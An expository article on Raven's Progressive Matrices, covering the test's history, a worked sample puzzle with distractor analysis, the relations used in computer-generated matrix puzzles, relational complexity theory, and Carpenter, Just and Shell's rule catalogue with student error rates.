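# Raven's Progressive Matrices and the relations behind matrix puzzles

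## How a matrix puzzle works and where Raven's test came from

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a family of non-verbal intelligence tests. Each question shows a grid of geometric figures with one missing, and a set of candidates from which the test-taker picks the one that completes the grid. The British psychologist John C. Raven devised the test in the 1930s and first published it in 1938. Schools, clinics and armies have used it widely, partly because the questions contain no words, so people can take it regardless of their language or reading ability. More recently, computer scientists have generated large numbers of puzzles of the same kind to test artificial intelligence.

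The puzzles look much alike, but nearly everyone solves some of them and very few people solve others. One possible reason is that their rules relate different numbers of figures. A solver can spot some rules by comparing two neighbouring figures, but has to consider three at once to spot others.

In the standard layout, the grid has three rows and three columns, making nine cells called panels. Eight panels contain figures, and the one at the bottom right is blank. Below the grid are the answer options, usually eight, and exactly one is correct. With eight options, blind guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. An attribute is a feature that can differ from panel to panel, such as shape, size, shade, number or position. A rule, or relation, is the regularity that an attribute follows across a row or column. The test's instructions are to look along the rows, then down the columns, work out the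 rules and use them to decide what belongs in the blank.

### A puzzle solved in full

The psychologists Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) kept real test items out of *What One Intelligence Test Measures* to protect the test's security, and drew stand-ins with the same rules but different figures. The puzzle below is an invented variation on their first stand-in. Every panel contains one shape with a line through it. The shape, the line's texture and the line's direction vary across the panels.

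| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | diamond, dark vertical line | square, striped vertical line | triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | square, clear horizontal line | triangle, dark horizontal line | diamond, striped horizontal line |
| Row 3 | triangle, striped oblique line | diamond, clear oblique line | (blank) |

The top and middle rows each contain a diamond, a square and a triangle, in different orders. If the bottom row follows the same pattern, its missing shape is a square. Each complete row also has one dark, one striped and one clear line, and the bottom row still lacks a dark one. The direction of the lines stays the same along each row and changes only from one row to the next, so the bottom row, which begins with two oblique lines, must end with a third. The missing figure is therefore a square with a dark oblique line.

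A solver who works down the columns reaches the same panel by slightly different reasoning, since each column contains all three directions. Most of the students Carpenter and colleagues studied worked by rows.

Here are eight options for the puzzle, with the rules that each one satisfies.

| Option | Content | Shape | Texture | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, striped oblique line | yes | no | yes |
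| 2 | square, clear vertical line | yes | no | no |
| 3 | triangle, dark horizontal line | no | yes | no |
| 4 | diamond, clear oblique line | no | no | yes |
| 5 | square, dark oblique line | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | square, dark horizontal line | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | diamond, dark oblique line | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | circle, two crossed dotted lines | no | no | no |

Someone who has found only the shape rule can discard options 3, 4, 7 and 8 and must guess among the other four. The texture rule then removes 1 and 2, and the direction rule removes 6. Whatever the order, any one rule leaves four options and any two leave two. The chance of a correct guess therefore rises from 12.5% with no rules to 25% with one and 50% with two, and being certain takes all three. The stand-in that Carpenter and colleagues drew has similar wrong options, including two that fit only the shape rule and one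 that fits only the texture rule.

This puzzle is easy by the test's standards, but it still takes some work. Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eyes of an average student who talked aloud while solving the real test item that their stand-in represents. The student's gaze moved 44 times within the grid before it reached any of the options. The student named the shapes first, then the lines, the shadings and the directions, typically with several seconds between rules, and settled on an answer after about sixty gazes.

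### What the wrong options contain

Wrong options are rarely arbitrary. In *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test*, Kunda, Soulières and colleagues (2016) sorted all 372 wrong options in the original 60-item form into four types, adapted from the manuals for the test's other forms.

A "repetition" option copies a panel next to the blank. Option 4 above duplicates the panel to the left of the blank, and someone matching by eye may choose it because it looks familiar. A "difference" option looks unlike the other options. It may be empty, combine all the figures, or contain something found nowhere else in the puzzle, as option 8 does. A "wrong principle" option copies or recombines material from elsewhere in the grid. Option 3 copies the central panel, while option 2 combines a square, a clear line and a vertical direction, which never occur together in the grid. An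 "incomplete correlate" is nearly right. Options 1, 6 and 7 each have one wrong attribute, as expected from a solver who found two rules and overlooked the third.

The sorting involved some judgment. Two coders agreed on 82% of their classifications before discussing them, and 130 of the 372 options fitted two descriptions, because an option can copy a neighbouring panel and also be almost correct. Kunda and colleagues settled such cases with a fixed order of priority, in which a copy of an adjacent panel always counts as a repetition, so the counts of error types depend partly on convention.

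Even so, people's mistakes have a pattern. In 1964 the psychologist A. R. Forbes analysed the errors of 2,256 people on the Advanced form of the test, which is meant for able adolescents and adults. As Kunda and colleagues summarise the results, incomplete correlates made up more than half of the errors among people of average and above-average ability, so their typical error was close to the right answer. Low scorers most often chose wrong-principle options. This contrast is less certain than it looks, because Forbes took the low scorers' errors from the first third of the items, the average scorers' from the middle third and the high scorers' from the last third, so each group was choosing among different wrong options. The mix of options limits which errors people can make. In the second item of the original form, for example, every wrong option is a difference option, so nobody can make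 any other kind of error. Babcock, who corrected for the mix in a 2002 study of 818 adults, still found that middle and high scorers favoured incomplete correlates, but low scorers showed no preference.

Near misses can give away the right answer because they cluster around it. In the sample puzzle, a square appears in four of the eight options, a dark line in four and an oblique line in four, while no other shape, texture or direction appears more than twice. Anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute will choose option 5 without looking at the grid. Kunda and colleagues cite 1981 work by White and Zammarelli, who found that many items in Raven's test can be solved in this way from the options alone.

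### Spearman, Raven and the three forms of the test

Raven was a student of Charles Spearman, the psychologist who had observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this overlap to a single general ability, which he called g, and also proposed many specific abilities. The term g describes what different tests share statistically but does not identify a mechanism. Spearman never precisely defined g, though he associated it with "the eduction of relations". Eduction, from the Latin for drawing out, means working out a connection that nobody has stated.

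In the 1930s Raven assisted the geneticist Lionel Penrose in a study of the causes of intellectual disability, which involved giving intelligence tests to whole families. He found the existing tests cumbersome to give in homes and schools, and their scores hard to interpret because each one mixed so many abilities. He wanted a simpler test that would measure Spearman's two components directly. *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Raven, 2000), an article by the inventor's son, defines eductive ability as the ability "to make meaning out of confusion" and reproductive ability as the ability to absorb, recall and repeat information that has already been made explicit. The elder Raven designed the matrices to measure eductive ability and a vocabulary test, the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scale, to measure reproductive ability. Among people of the same age, the two scores correlate at about 0.5.

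Eductive ability is close to what another psychologist, Raymond Cattell, later called fluid intelligence: the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Cattell contrasted it with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person builds up through schooling and experience, which they would use to define a rare word. Working out the pattern of lines in the sample puzzle draws mostly on fluid intelligence, because no fact learned at school gives the answer.

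Psychologists often discuss fluid intelligence together with working memory, the limited capacity to hold and update information while using it. According to estimates in the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, people can hold about four chunks of information at a time and lose them within 15 to 20 seconds unless they rehearse them. A solver of the sample puzzle has to remember "square" and "dark" while checking the directions of the lines, which is manageable, but some late items in the Advanced form involve four or five rules, close to the limit. Researchers have repeatedly proposed that working memory is the core of fluid intelligence. The 2023 paper *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* argues against this view but describes the grounds for it as strong.

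Raven's original test is now called the Standard Progressive Matrices. It has five sets of twelve items, A to E. Items in sets A and B have six options and the rest have eight, so guessing throughout would give an average score of 8.5 out of 60. People of almost any age can take the test, but it poorly separates the very weak from the weak and the very able from the able. Two other forms cover these extremes. The Coloured Progressive Matrices, for young children, the elderly and people with impairments, keeps sets A and B, adds a third set between them and has coloured backgrounds on most pages. The Advanced Progressive Matrices has a twelve-item Set I, often used for practice or a rough estimate, and a harder 36-item Set II.

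The tests spread quickly beyond research. From 1942 every entrant to the British armed forces took a 20-minute version of the Standard form, and armies elsewhere adopted it too. Clinicians and researchers use the tests with patients, children and old people when they want to rely on language as little as possible.

Psychologists interpret a raw score by comparing it with norms, the scores of a large sample of people of the same age. Raven established the first full norms in 1938 with 1,407 children in Ipswich, England. A sample of 11,621 twelve-year-olds in Surrey scored much the same in 1952, but the British norms of 1979 were far higher. The younger Raven reports that children aged ten and a half at the 5th percentile in 1979 did about as well as 14-year-olds at the 5th percentile in 1938. He concluded that the abilities people usually consider central to intelligence are much more open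 to environmental influence than psychologists had thought.

### Easy items, hard items and Forbes's norms

"Progressive" means that the items get harder, both within a set and from one set to the next. The method that works on them also changes. In 1974, according to Carpenter and colleagues, the psychologist Earl Hunt pointed out that a person can solve the first several items in Set I of the Advanced form perceptually, for example by continuing a line. Such an item resembles a sheet of patterned wallpaper with a hole in it. The solver extends the lines that reach the edges of the hole and picks the piece on which they join up, without using rules about rows and columns.

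Continuing the nearby pattern fails on the sample puzzle. The panels to the left of the blank and above it both contain a diamond, which suggests another diamond, but the correct option contains a square. The solver has to work out how the three panels of a complete row relate to one another and then apply that relation to an incomplete row. The later items of Set I and most of Set II require this kind of analysis, so someone who only continues patterns could solve a few early items and then get stuck.

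Forbes's data show that the items in Set II vary widely in difficulty. His 2,256 test-takers were applicants for telephone engineering jobs, students at a teacher training college and Royal Air Force recruits. Carpenter and colleagues describe them as British adults, Kunda and colleagues as adolescents and adults aged 15 to 30. Hardly anyone failed the first items, and the error rate rises almost without interruption to the last few, which very few people solved. The error rates for those last items somewhat overstate their difficulty because they include people who ran out of time. The overall ranking still seems reliable, since Forbes's error rates correlated at 0.91 with those of twelve students whom Carpenter and colleagues tested on 27 of the items.

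University students' scores also vary widely. For *Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices*, Bors and Stokes (1998) gave Set II to 506 first-year students, whose scores ranged from 6 to 35 out of 36, with a mean of about 22. The lowest score was barely above the average of 4.5 expected from guessing. The first twelve items did little to distinguish between students, as expected of items that most people get right.

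Raven constructed his items around six kinds of problem, which correspond roughly to the rules that Carpenter and colleagues later catalogued, and he ranked the six by intuition and clinical experience. Later revisers of the test used Forbes's error rates to decide which items to keep and in what order to print them, without any theory of how people reason. An item's position in Set II therefore reflects how many people failed it, but not why they failed it. For example, items 1 and 34 both contain only the kinds of rule found in the sample puzzle, with three rules in item 1 and four in item 34. In a group of 22 students whom Carpenter and colleagues tested, 9% failed item 1 and 73% failed item 34.

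## The five relations and how many panels each one joins

Researchers need exact definitions of the rules before they can ask whether the kind of rule explains why people fail an item. Computer-generated puzzles have such definitions, because a program can only draw rules that someone has spelled out. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind generated over a million matrix puzzles from five relations: progression, OR, AND, XOR and consistent union. They drew on Carpenter and colleagues' 1990 catalogue, which uses different names. For example, *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023) notes that consistent union is also called "distribution-of-3".

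### A worked row for each relation

Some relations treat a panel as a single value, such as 3 for the number of shapes in a panel with three triangles. Others treat it as a set, a collection in which order and repetition do not matter. A panel with a vertical line and a circle is {vertical, circle}, and a blank panel is the empty set. DeepMind's puzzles have six line types (two diagonals, a vertical, a horizontal, a diamond and a circle), and one panel can contain several of them.

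| Relation | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 2 triangles | 3 triangles | 4 triangles |
| OR | {vertical, horizontal} | {horizontal, circle} | {vertical, horizontal, circle} |
| AND | {vertical, horizontal} | {horizontal, circle} | {horizontal} |
| XOR | {vertical, horizontal} | {horizontal, circle} | {vertical, circle} |
| Consistent union | diamond | square | triangle |

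In a progression, the value rises along the row. Barrett and colleagues require only that the values strictly increase, but *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022), which presents a puzzle-solving program, describes the values in the same puzzles as rising by exactly one per panel. If a bottom row starts with five and six triangles, steps of one give seven, but a strict increase also allows eight or nine. Under the looser rule, the puzzle has a unique answer only if the other attributes or the list of options exclude eight and nine.

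OR keeps every element that appears in at least one of the first two panels. AND keeps only the elements they share. XOR, short for "exclusive or", keeps the elements that appear in exactly one of the two panels. If the bottom row of a puzzle starts with {diamond, vertical} and {vertical, circle}, the missing panel is {diamond, vertical, circle} under OR, {vertical} under AND and {diamond, circle} under XOR.

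The same three operations work on shapes, sizes and shades if the solver treats a panel as the set of values present in it. For example, if the first panel contains squares and triangles and the second contains only triangles, the third contains only squares under XOR, both shapes under OR and only triangles under AND. The number of each shape doesn't matter. People may find this less natural than combining lines. Barrett and colleagues suggest that someone who has mastered XOR on colours could still be unsure what it means for sizes or shapes.

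In a consistent union, every row contains the same values in any order. In the previous section's sample puzzle, shape and texture followed this rule along the rows, and direction followed it down the columns. DeepMind's relations can also apply to either rows or columns, but none of the five is a rule that a value stays constant along a row, as direction did.

Rows can repeat the same order of values. If the bottom row repeats the middle row's order, the panel above the blank shows the missing value, and a solver can copy it without understanding the rule. The later RAVEN puzzles use a stricter version, called "distribute three", which prevents this by requiring a different order in each row.

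Some relations do not suit some attributes. Line types have no natural order, so they cannot form a progression. The number of shapes can follow a progression or a consistent union, while their positions can follow OR, AND or XOR. A shape's size, shade and type, and a line's shade, can each follow any of the five relations. This gives 29 combinations of relation, object and attribute.

### When a row cannot tell OR from XOR

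OR and XOR differ only in how they treat shared elements. If the first two panels are {vertical} and {circle}, both relations give {vertical, circle}. A solver who sees only rows with no shared elements cannot tell which relation applies.

The ambiguity is a flaw only if the bottom row's panels overlap, because otherwise OR and XOR give the same answer. With {vertical, diamond} and {diamond, circle} in the bottom row, OR keeps the diamond and XOR removes it, and the complete rows support both answers equally. At least one complete row must contain an overlap to distinguish the two relations.

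Wang and Su (2015) turned this kind of requirement into a formal test in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*. They collect all the constraints that both complete rows satisfy and require that exactly one answer option satisfy them all. If neither complete row has overlaps, both rows satisfy OR and XOR. If the bottom row does have an overlap, no option can satisfy both relations, so the puzzle fails the test.

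OR and AND also give the same result when the first two panels are identical: both repeat that panel, while XOR leaves the third panel empty. XOR and AND give the same result only if both panels are empty. One row is enough to separate all three relations if its first two panels share an element and at least one of them has an element the other lacks. The row in the table above, whose first two panels share a horizontal line, separates all three.

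Even a well-chosen row tests the distinction only if the wrong options are also well chosen. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) gave neural networks a complete row of three panels that followed OR, AND, XOR or progression. The networks then had to choose which of four options completed a second row by the same relation. In one version, the wrong options had random values. In the other, each wrong option completed the second row by a different relation, so the networks needed the first row to identify the right option.

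Hill and colleagues also trained a network that never saw the first row. It reached 97% accuracy with random wrong options, presumably because it could pick the only option that completed any relation. With the competing options it reached 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A correct answer to an OR puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the solver has identified OR, unless the XOR and AND answers are also among the options.

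### Why OR, AND and XOR form a group

These three operations are among 16 possible rules. Any one element, such as the vertical line, can be in neither of the first two panels, only the first, only the second, or both. In each of these four cases, a rule that treats all elements alike must either put the element in the third panel or leave it out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules.

Eight rules never add an element that was absent from both of the first two panels. Four of these also give the same result when the first two panels are swapped, because they treat an element found only in the first panel the same way as one found only in the second. These four differ only in whether they keep elements found in just one panel and whether they keep elements found in both. One of them always leaves the third panel empty, and the other three are OR, AND and XOR.

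| Where the element appears | OR | AND | XOR | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither panel | out | out | out | out |
| First panel only | in | out | in | in |
| Second panel only | in | out | in | out |
| Both panels | in | in | out | out |

The last column shows figure subtraction, which removes from the first panel any figure that also appears in the second. Subtracting {horizontal, circle} from {vertical, horizontal} leaves {vertical}, but swapping the panels leaves {circle}. Because subtraction depends on the order of the panels, it is not part of the group, and neither is copying one panel.

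Older sets of puzzles did include subtraction. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of such work, starting with a 1986 study by Hornke and Habon. In that study, university students followed a fixed procedure to build 648 puzzles by hand from a list of rules that included addition, subtraction, intersection (AND) and exclusive union (XOR).

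The five relations don't include subtraction, but XOR gives the same result when everything in the second panel also appears in the first. In the earlier example, the first panel has squares and triangles and the second has only triangles, so both operations leave squares. A solver who knows XOR can therefore complete any subtraction row of this kind.

### One panel, two panels or three

Barrett and colleagues sort the five relations by how many panels go into computing them. Progression is unary because a function of one panel gives the next. OR, AND and XOR are binary because two independently chosen panels determine the third. Consistent union is ternary because all three panels together must meet a condition. Barrett and colleagues call this "a possible categorization" and do not present it as a theory of difficulty.

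The division comes from Wang and Su, who needed it to write a program that generates puzzles. For a logical relation, their program picks two random values and computes the third. For a consistent union, it picks a collection of values and puts them in an arbitrary order. The categories describe these procedures well, but a solver sees only the finished panels and has to infer the procedure, so the number of panels each relation joins is different for the solver.

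In a progression, a program that knows the step can make each panel from the previous one, but a solver who sees only a panel with three triangles cannot tell whether the number is rising, falling or staying the same. The solver needs two panels to notice a change and a third to see that it continues. On the RAVEN puzzles, the program in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* measures the difference between each pair of neighbouring panels in a row, checks that the differences agree, and then adds the step to the panel beside the blank.

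If the values only have to increase, as Barrett and colleagues put it, even the generating procedure is not strictly unary, because the first panel limits the second without determining it. For example, three triangles could be followed by four, five or more.

In an XOR row, every element appears in exactly two panels or in none. An element in only one of the first two panels also appears in the third, while an element in both or neither does not. For example, in the row {vertical, horizontal}, {horizontal, circle}, {vertical, circle}, each of the three elements appears in two panels. XOR can therefore be stated without mentioning inputs or outputs.

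Under this description, the three panels are interchangeable, and any two determine the third. OR lacks this symmetry. If the first panel is {vertical, horizontal} and the third is {vertical, horizontal, circle}, the second must contain the circle but could also contain either line, both, or neither, which leaves four possibilities. Under XOR, the second panel could only be {circle}.

XOR even fits Wang and Su's definition of a ternary relation, in which some function of all three panels gives the same constant in every row. Combining the three panels of an XOR row by XOR always gives the empty set. Combining the three panels by XOR in a consistent union of a diamond, a square and a triangle always gives {diamond, square, triangle}. The two relations differ in the constant, yet XOR counts as binary and consistent union as ternary.

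Yang and colleagues note that unary relations are mathematically a subset of binary ones, and binary relations a subset of ternary ones. Any of these rules can therefore be written as a condition on three panels, and a program could generate every puzzle with ternary relations alone. They still favor keeping the three categories because people probably need different working memory and goal management to interpret the same pattern as unary, binary or ternary. That is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and cite no measurements.

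Consistent union needs information from outside the row. If a bottom row starts with a triangle and a square, the solver has to look at another row to learn whether the third shape should be a circle, a star or something else. With OR, AND and XOR, the solver needs another row only to work out which operation applies. A solver told "XOR" can complete the bottom row without looking at another row, but one told "consistent union" still has to look up the values.

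A second row can also be needed to tell a consistent union from a progression. A row with two, three and four triangles fits both. If the next row has three, four and five, the rule is a progression, and if it has four, two and three, the rule is a consistent union.

| Relation | Category | Panels needed to notice it | Panels needed to fill the blank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | unary | two to suggest it, three to check it | one, plus the step |
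| OR, AND, XOR | binary | three, with an overlap | two |
| Consistent union | ternary | six, in two complete rows | two, plus the set |

The categories put the relations in a sensible order for noticing them. But once the solver has found the rule, consistent union needs no more panels from the bottom row than OR does.

### Counting variables instead of panels

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the number of interacting variables that a person has to consider at the same time. They measure it at the hardest step, assuming people use the least demanding strategy available to them. A task with many steps can still have low complexity if each step is easy, as in counting the peas in a box.

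One of their examples is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation joins two variables, money and restaurant. The importance of the occasion might also affect the choice, and might affect it more for someone with plenty of money. The person then has to consider three variables together. If hunger changes the effects of money and the occasion, there are four.

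Halford and colleagues count a relation's result as well as its inputs. Changing a number's sign is therefore a binary relation, because it joins the number to its negative, and addition is ternary because it joins two numbers to their sum. Their count is one higher than Barrett and colleagues' for any rule that computes one panel from others. A progression with a known step joins two variables, and OR, AND and XOR each join three. A consistent union also joins three variables, which are the values in the three panels of a row.

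Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can handle about four variables at once, though they describe this as a soft limit. They base the estimate mainly on studies of memory and visual search, which suggest that people process three to five items in parallel. They also asked academics and graduate students to name the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction has four variables, because it joins three causes and an outcome. The survey is weak evidence by itself, since it measured what 30 people said they could do, but it agrees with the other studies. If the limit is right, adults can handle each of the five relations when it occurs alone.

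People can reduce the load in two ways. They can chunk several variables into one, as when a driver reads a speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time. They can also segment a task into smaller steps and do them one after another. With a consistent union, the solver can do both, remembering "diamond, square, triangle" as a unit and then ticking off the shapes already in the bottom row.

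Because of such shortcuts, Halford and colleagues check whether a relation that seems to join three variables needs all three at once. They split it into relations between pairs, then recombine the pairs. If this recovers the original relation exactly, the pairs were enough. For instance, "monotonically larger" breaks down into "the first is larger than the second" and "the second is larger than the third". A progression that only has to increase breaks down the same way.

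A solver can't check whether a row has equal steps of unknown size by comparing two panels at a time. In the row 3, 4, 7, each pair could belong to a row with equal steps: 3 and 4 could begin 3, 4, 5, while 4 and 7 could end 1, 4, 7, and 3 and 7 could be the ends of 3, 5, 7. The solver has to consider all three numbers to see that the steps differ. If the step is known, comparing neighbouring pairs is enough.

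Under this test, a consistent union on a known set of three values surprisingly breaks down completely into pairs. If no two panels in a row match, the row must contain all three values, so a solver can check the relation by comparing two panels at a time.

XOR can only be checked by looking at all three panels in a row together. An element may appear in both, one or neither of any two panels in a valid row, so comparing two panels rules nothing out. For example, three panels that each contain a vertical line violate XOR, but any two of them could belong to a valid row.

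OR and AND fall in between. Under OR, the third panel contains everything in the first and everything in the second, and a solver can discover each of these facts by comparing two panels. The only violation that such comparisons miss is an element in the third panel that is in neither of the others. Under AND, everything in the third panel is also in both of the others, and the only violation that comparing two panels at a time misses is an element that the first two share but the third lacks.

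### What the two counts predict

| Relation | Panels, by Barrett and colleagues' division | Variables, by Halford and colleagues' definitions | Variables after splitting into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 1 | 2 with a known step | 2 with a known step |
| OR, AND, XOR | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Consistent union | 3 | 3 | 2 with a known set |

If difficulty rises with the number of panels, progression should be the easiest relation and consistent union the hardest, with the three logical relations equally hard in between. Under relational complexity, progression should also be easy, but consistent union should be no harder than the logical relations, and easier than them for anyone who knows the set and compares panels in pairs. The two accounts disagree most clearly about consistent union, so the fair test would compare it with OR, AND and XOR on the same attribute, in puzzles with only one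 rule.

Neither count distinguishes XOR from OR, but the pairwise comparisons suggest a difference, because a solver who looks at two panels at a time will find part of the OR pattern and none of the XOR pattern. Barrett and colleagues' best network did worse on XOR than on OR, though a network may fail for different reasons than a person.

The prediction for consistent union also depends on a condition that Halford and colleagues attach to their test. Splitting a relation into pairs lowers its complexity only if people have a procedure for doing so, and keeping track of the pieces can add to the load. Someone who has never seen a consistent union may not think of listing the values in a row, so the relation could be hard for them to find even if it is easy to apply.

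Researchers now also use relational complexity to test AI models. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, all since replaced by their makers, on number matrices with up to 30 rows and columns. The study assigns a complexity of 1 to a constant value and 2 to a progression. For a matrix with n columns, it assigns n to both a permutation, in which every row contains the same n values in a different order, and a rule in which the last entry depends on the sum of the others.

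All three models solved the constant and progression puzzles almost perfectly, and their accuracy was still 91% at the largest size. On permutations of that size, Claude and Gemini fell to about 12%, no better than guessing among eight options, and GPT 5.2's accuracy dropped by nearly 40%. On sums, only GPT 5.2 beat guessing in matrices with nine columns, at 21%, and all three failed on larger ones. Size alone cannot explain these failures, since the models did well on progressions in equally large matrices.

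It is less clear whether complexity in Halford and colleagues' sense explains the results. A solver can add a row of numbers by keeping a running total, which involves only the old total, the next entry and the new total at each step. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* accepts this kind of reasoning for a chemistry task, to which it assigns a complexity of 2 because a model can compare molecules one at a time with a shared formula. It also assigns 2 to an example puzzle in which two known panels determine the third, but 3 to a sum in a three-column matrix, where two entries also determine the third. The results show that these models struggled with rules that draw on many entries, but not that the models had to consider all those entries at once.

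Both counts also apply to one rule at a time, but many matrix puzzles contain several. For example, Items 1 and 34 of Raven's Advanced form get the same score on either count, although people fail them at very different rates. Adding distracting attributes, which vary at random and follow no rule, doesn't change either count. But Yang and colleagues report that people found Wang and Su's generated puzzles much harder with these attributes added.

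## Carpenter, Just and Shell's catalogue of rules and the errors students made

To compare the panel and variable counts with human errors, researchers need a list of the rules in each item. Carpenter and colleagues listed the rules for the Advanced form and recorded which items students failed, partly to build two computer programs that imitate the students. Their error rates for single rules rise from progression, to addition and subtraction, to consistent union, as the panel count predicts. But the evidence for that order is weak, because one of the rates comes mainly from two items and XOR never occurs alone.

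### Five rules and their later counterparts

Five types of rule describe almost all the items that Carpenter and colleagues examined. The table gives an example of each type and the closest of the five relations in DeepMind's puzzles.

| Rule in the 1990 catalogue | Example row | Closest later relation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | a vertical line in all three panels (the next row has horizontal lines) | none |
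| Quantitative pairwise progression | one, two, three black squares | progression |
| Figure addition | {vertical}, {circle}, {vertical, circle} | OR |
| Figure subtraction (same catalogue entry as addition) | {vertical, circle}, {circle}, {vertical} | none, though XOR gives the same result here |
| Distribution of three values | diamond, square, triangle | consistent union |
| Distribution of two values | {vertical, horizontal}, {horizontal, V}, {vertical, V} | XOR |
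| (no entry) | {vertical, horizontal}, {horizontal, circle}, {horizontal} | AND |

Barrett and colleagues don't include the constant-in-a-row rule, but an attribute that follows no rule in their puzzles can keep one value across the whole matrix. Carpenter and colleagues call this pattern "constant everywhere". It is so obvious that they overlooked it in their own analysis of the items, and their students didn't mention it either.

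Figure addition resembles OR but is a little broader. If a solver superimposes two panels, a line that appears in both appears only once in the result, as under OR. But under the catalogue's rule, figures can also be placed side by side, so one dot and two dots could make three dots, which adds numbers rather than taking a union of sets.

In a distribution of two values, an element appears in two panels of the row and is missing from the third. This is the symmetrical description of XOR from the previous section. Carpenter and colleagues note that "figure addition modulo 2" would describe the same rows. In arithmetic modulo 2, one plus one is zero, so an element in both of the first two panels is missing from the third.

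The catalogue has no separate rule for AND. In an AND row, an element shared by the first two panels appears in all three, and any other element appears in only one. In the example, the horizontal line would count as a constant, but no rule in the catalogue covers the vertical line and the circle, which each appear in only one panel.

Two of the items the students took, numbers 18 and 19 of Set II, fit none of the five rules. But the rules seem to apply beyond Raven's own puzzles. In 1972 Jacobs and Vandeventer analysed figure puzzles from 166 intelligence tests and found that 12 relations accounted for many of them. The 12 include a close counterpart to each of the five rules, among them "unique addition", their name for distribution of two.

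### Rows that fit two rules

Some rows have more than one correct description. Suppose an arrow points to twelve o'clock, then four o'clock, then eight o'clock. A solver can describe the row as a distribution of three values, one for each direction, or as a progression in which the arrow turns 120 degrees clockwise at each step. Both descriptions work as long as the arrow turns the same way in every row.

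This is a problem for the panel count, since the same row is unary under one description and ternary under the other. When an item allowed two descriptions, Carpenter and colleagues listed the one their highest-scoring students mentioned most often. The catalogue therefore partly records how good solvers saw the items. A weaker student may have been looking for a different rule in the same figures.

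Distribution of two also overlaps with addition and subtraction. One item adds certain figures in one row and subtracts them in another. A single rule, XOR, covers both cases, but students who explained the item usually described the rule as addition or subtraction.

### Two experiments with students

In the first experiment, 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University solved 34 of the 48 items in the Advanced form while thinking aloud. An eye tracker recorded where they looked 60 times a second. Some of the other items were left out because the screen could not show their fine grids and cross-hatching. Forbes's norms show little connection between such detail and difficulty, so omitting these items probably did not distort the results much.

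Talking and being watched might have changed how the students worked, so Carpenter and colleagues also gave the test to 19 other students who worked silently and unobserved. The two groups' error rates on the 27 items from Set II correlated at 0.93, although the control group made fewer errors overall (25% against 33%).

In the second experiment, 22 students worked silently on 40 items in two sessions about a week apart. After answering each item, they described the rules behind their choice. About half the items came from the Advanced form and the rest from the Standard form, which supplied more examples of the difficult rules.

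The table below shows how often students failed each kind of item. A rule token is one occurrence of a rule, so an item in which shape and texture each follow a distribution of three has two tokens. The token counts exclude constants.

| Rules in the item | Tokens | Items in first experiment | Errors, first experiment | Errors, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 1 | 8 | 6% | 9% |
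| Addition or subtraction | 1 | 6 | 17% | 13% |
| Distribution of three | 1 | 2 | 29% | 25% |
| Distribution of three | 2 | 6 | 29% | 21% |
| Two different rules | 2 | 2 | 48% | 54% |
| Distribution of two | 3 or 4 | 4 | 56% | 42% |
| Distributions of two and three | 4 | 2 | 59% | 54% |
| Distribution of three | 3 | 2 | 66% | 77% |

Constants seem to have made almost no difference to an item's difficulty. Six items with a constant had an average error rate of 30% and took 38.9 seconds, while eight comparable items without one had 28% and took 41.9 seconds. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a constant is easy because the solver has to remember only one value.

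### Two panels or three

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the error rate for progression was low because a student can find the rule by comparing only two panels. One square followed by two squares, for example, suggests the rule. They argue that the other rules require the student to consider all three panels at once. A student who compares only two neighbouring panels cannot see that a row contains a diamond, a square and a triangle, or that the third panel is the sum of the first two. The think-aloud recordings fit this explanation, because students who struggled often kept looking for a single relation between two panels that would explain the whole row.

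Progressions may tend to involve noticeable figures, but that alone cannot explain why they are easy. Jan Maarten Schraagen tested this in the same laboratory with puzzles that each contained a progression and a distribution of two. Every puzzle had two versions, with the figures swapped between the rules. Solvers found the progression first in 83% of 86 correct solutions.

The error rates are weaker evidence. In the first experiment, the rate for progression comes from six errors in 96 attempts at eight items, while the rate for a single distribution of three comes from seven errors in only 24 attempts at two items. Five of the 12 students failed one of these two items (number 7 of Set I) and two failed the other (number 17 of Set II). In the second experiment the order reversed, with 14% failing number 7 and 23% failing number 17.

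A progression is easy on its own but can be hard when combined with another rule. Item 26 of Set II combines one progression with one distribution of three, and 50% of the students in the first experiment and 67% in the second failed it. Both error rates are far above those for either rule alone.

### Why XOR never occurs alone

The error rates for distribution of two are high, at 56% and 42%, but every item that contains this rule has at least three tokens. The rates therefore mix the difficulty of the rule with the difficulty of keeping track of several tokens.

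A fairer comparison uses items with exactly three tokens. In the first experiment, the two items with three distributions of two had error rates of 42% and 67%, compared with 58% and 75% for the two items with three distributions of three. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where the rates were 45% and 27%, compared with 95% and 73%. XOR (distribution of two) was therefore easier than consistent union (distribution of three), as the panel count predicts, but with only two items of each kind, something else in the figures could easily explain the difference.

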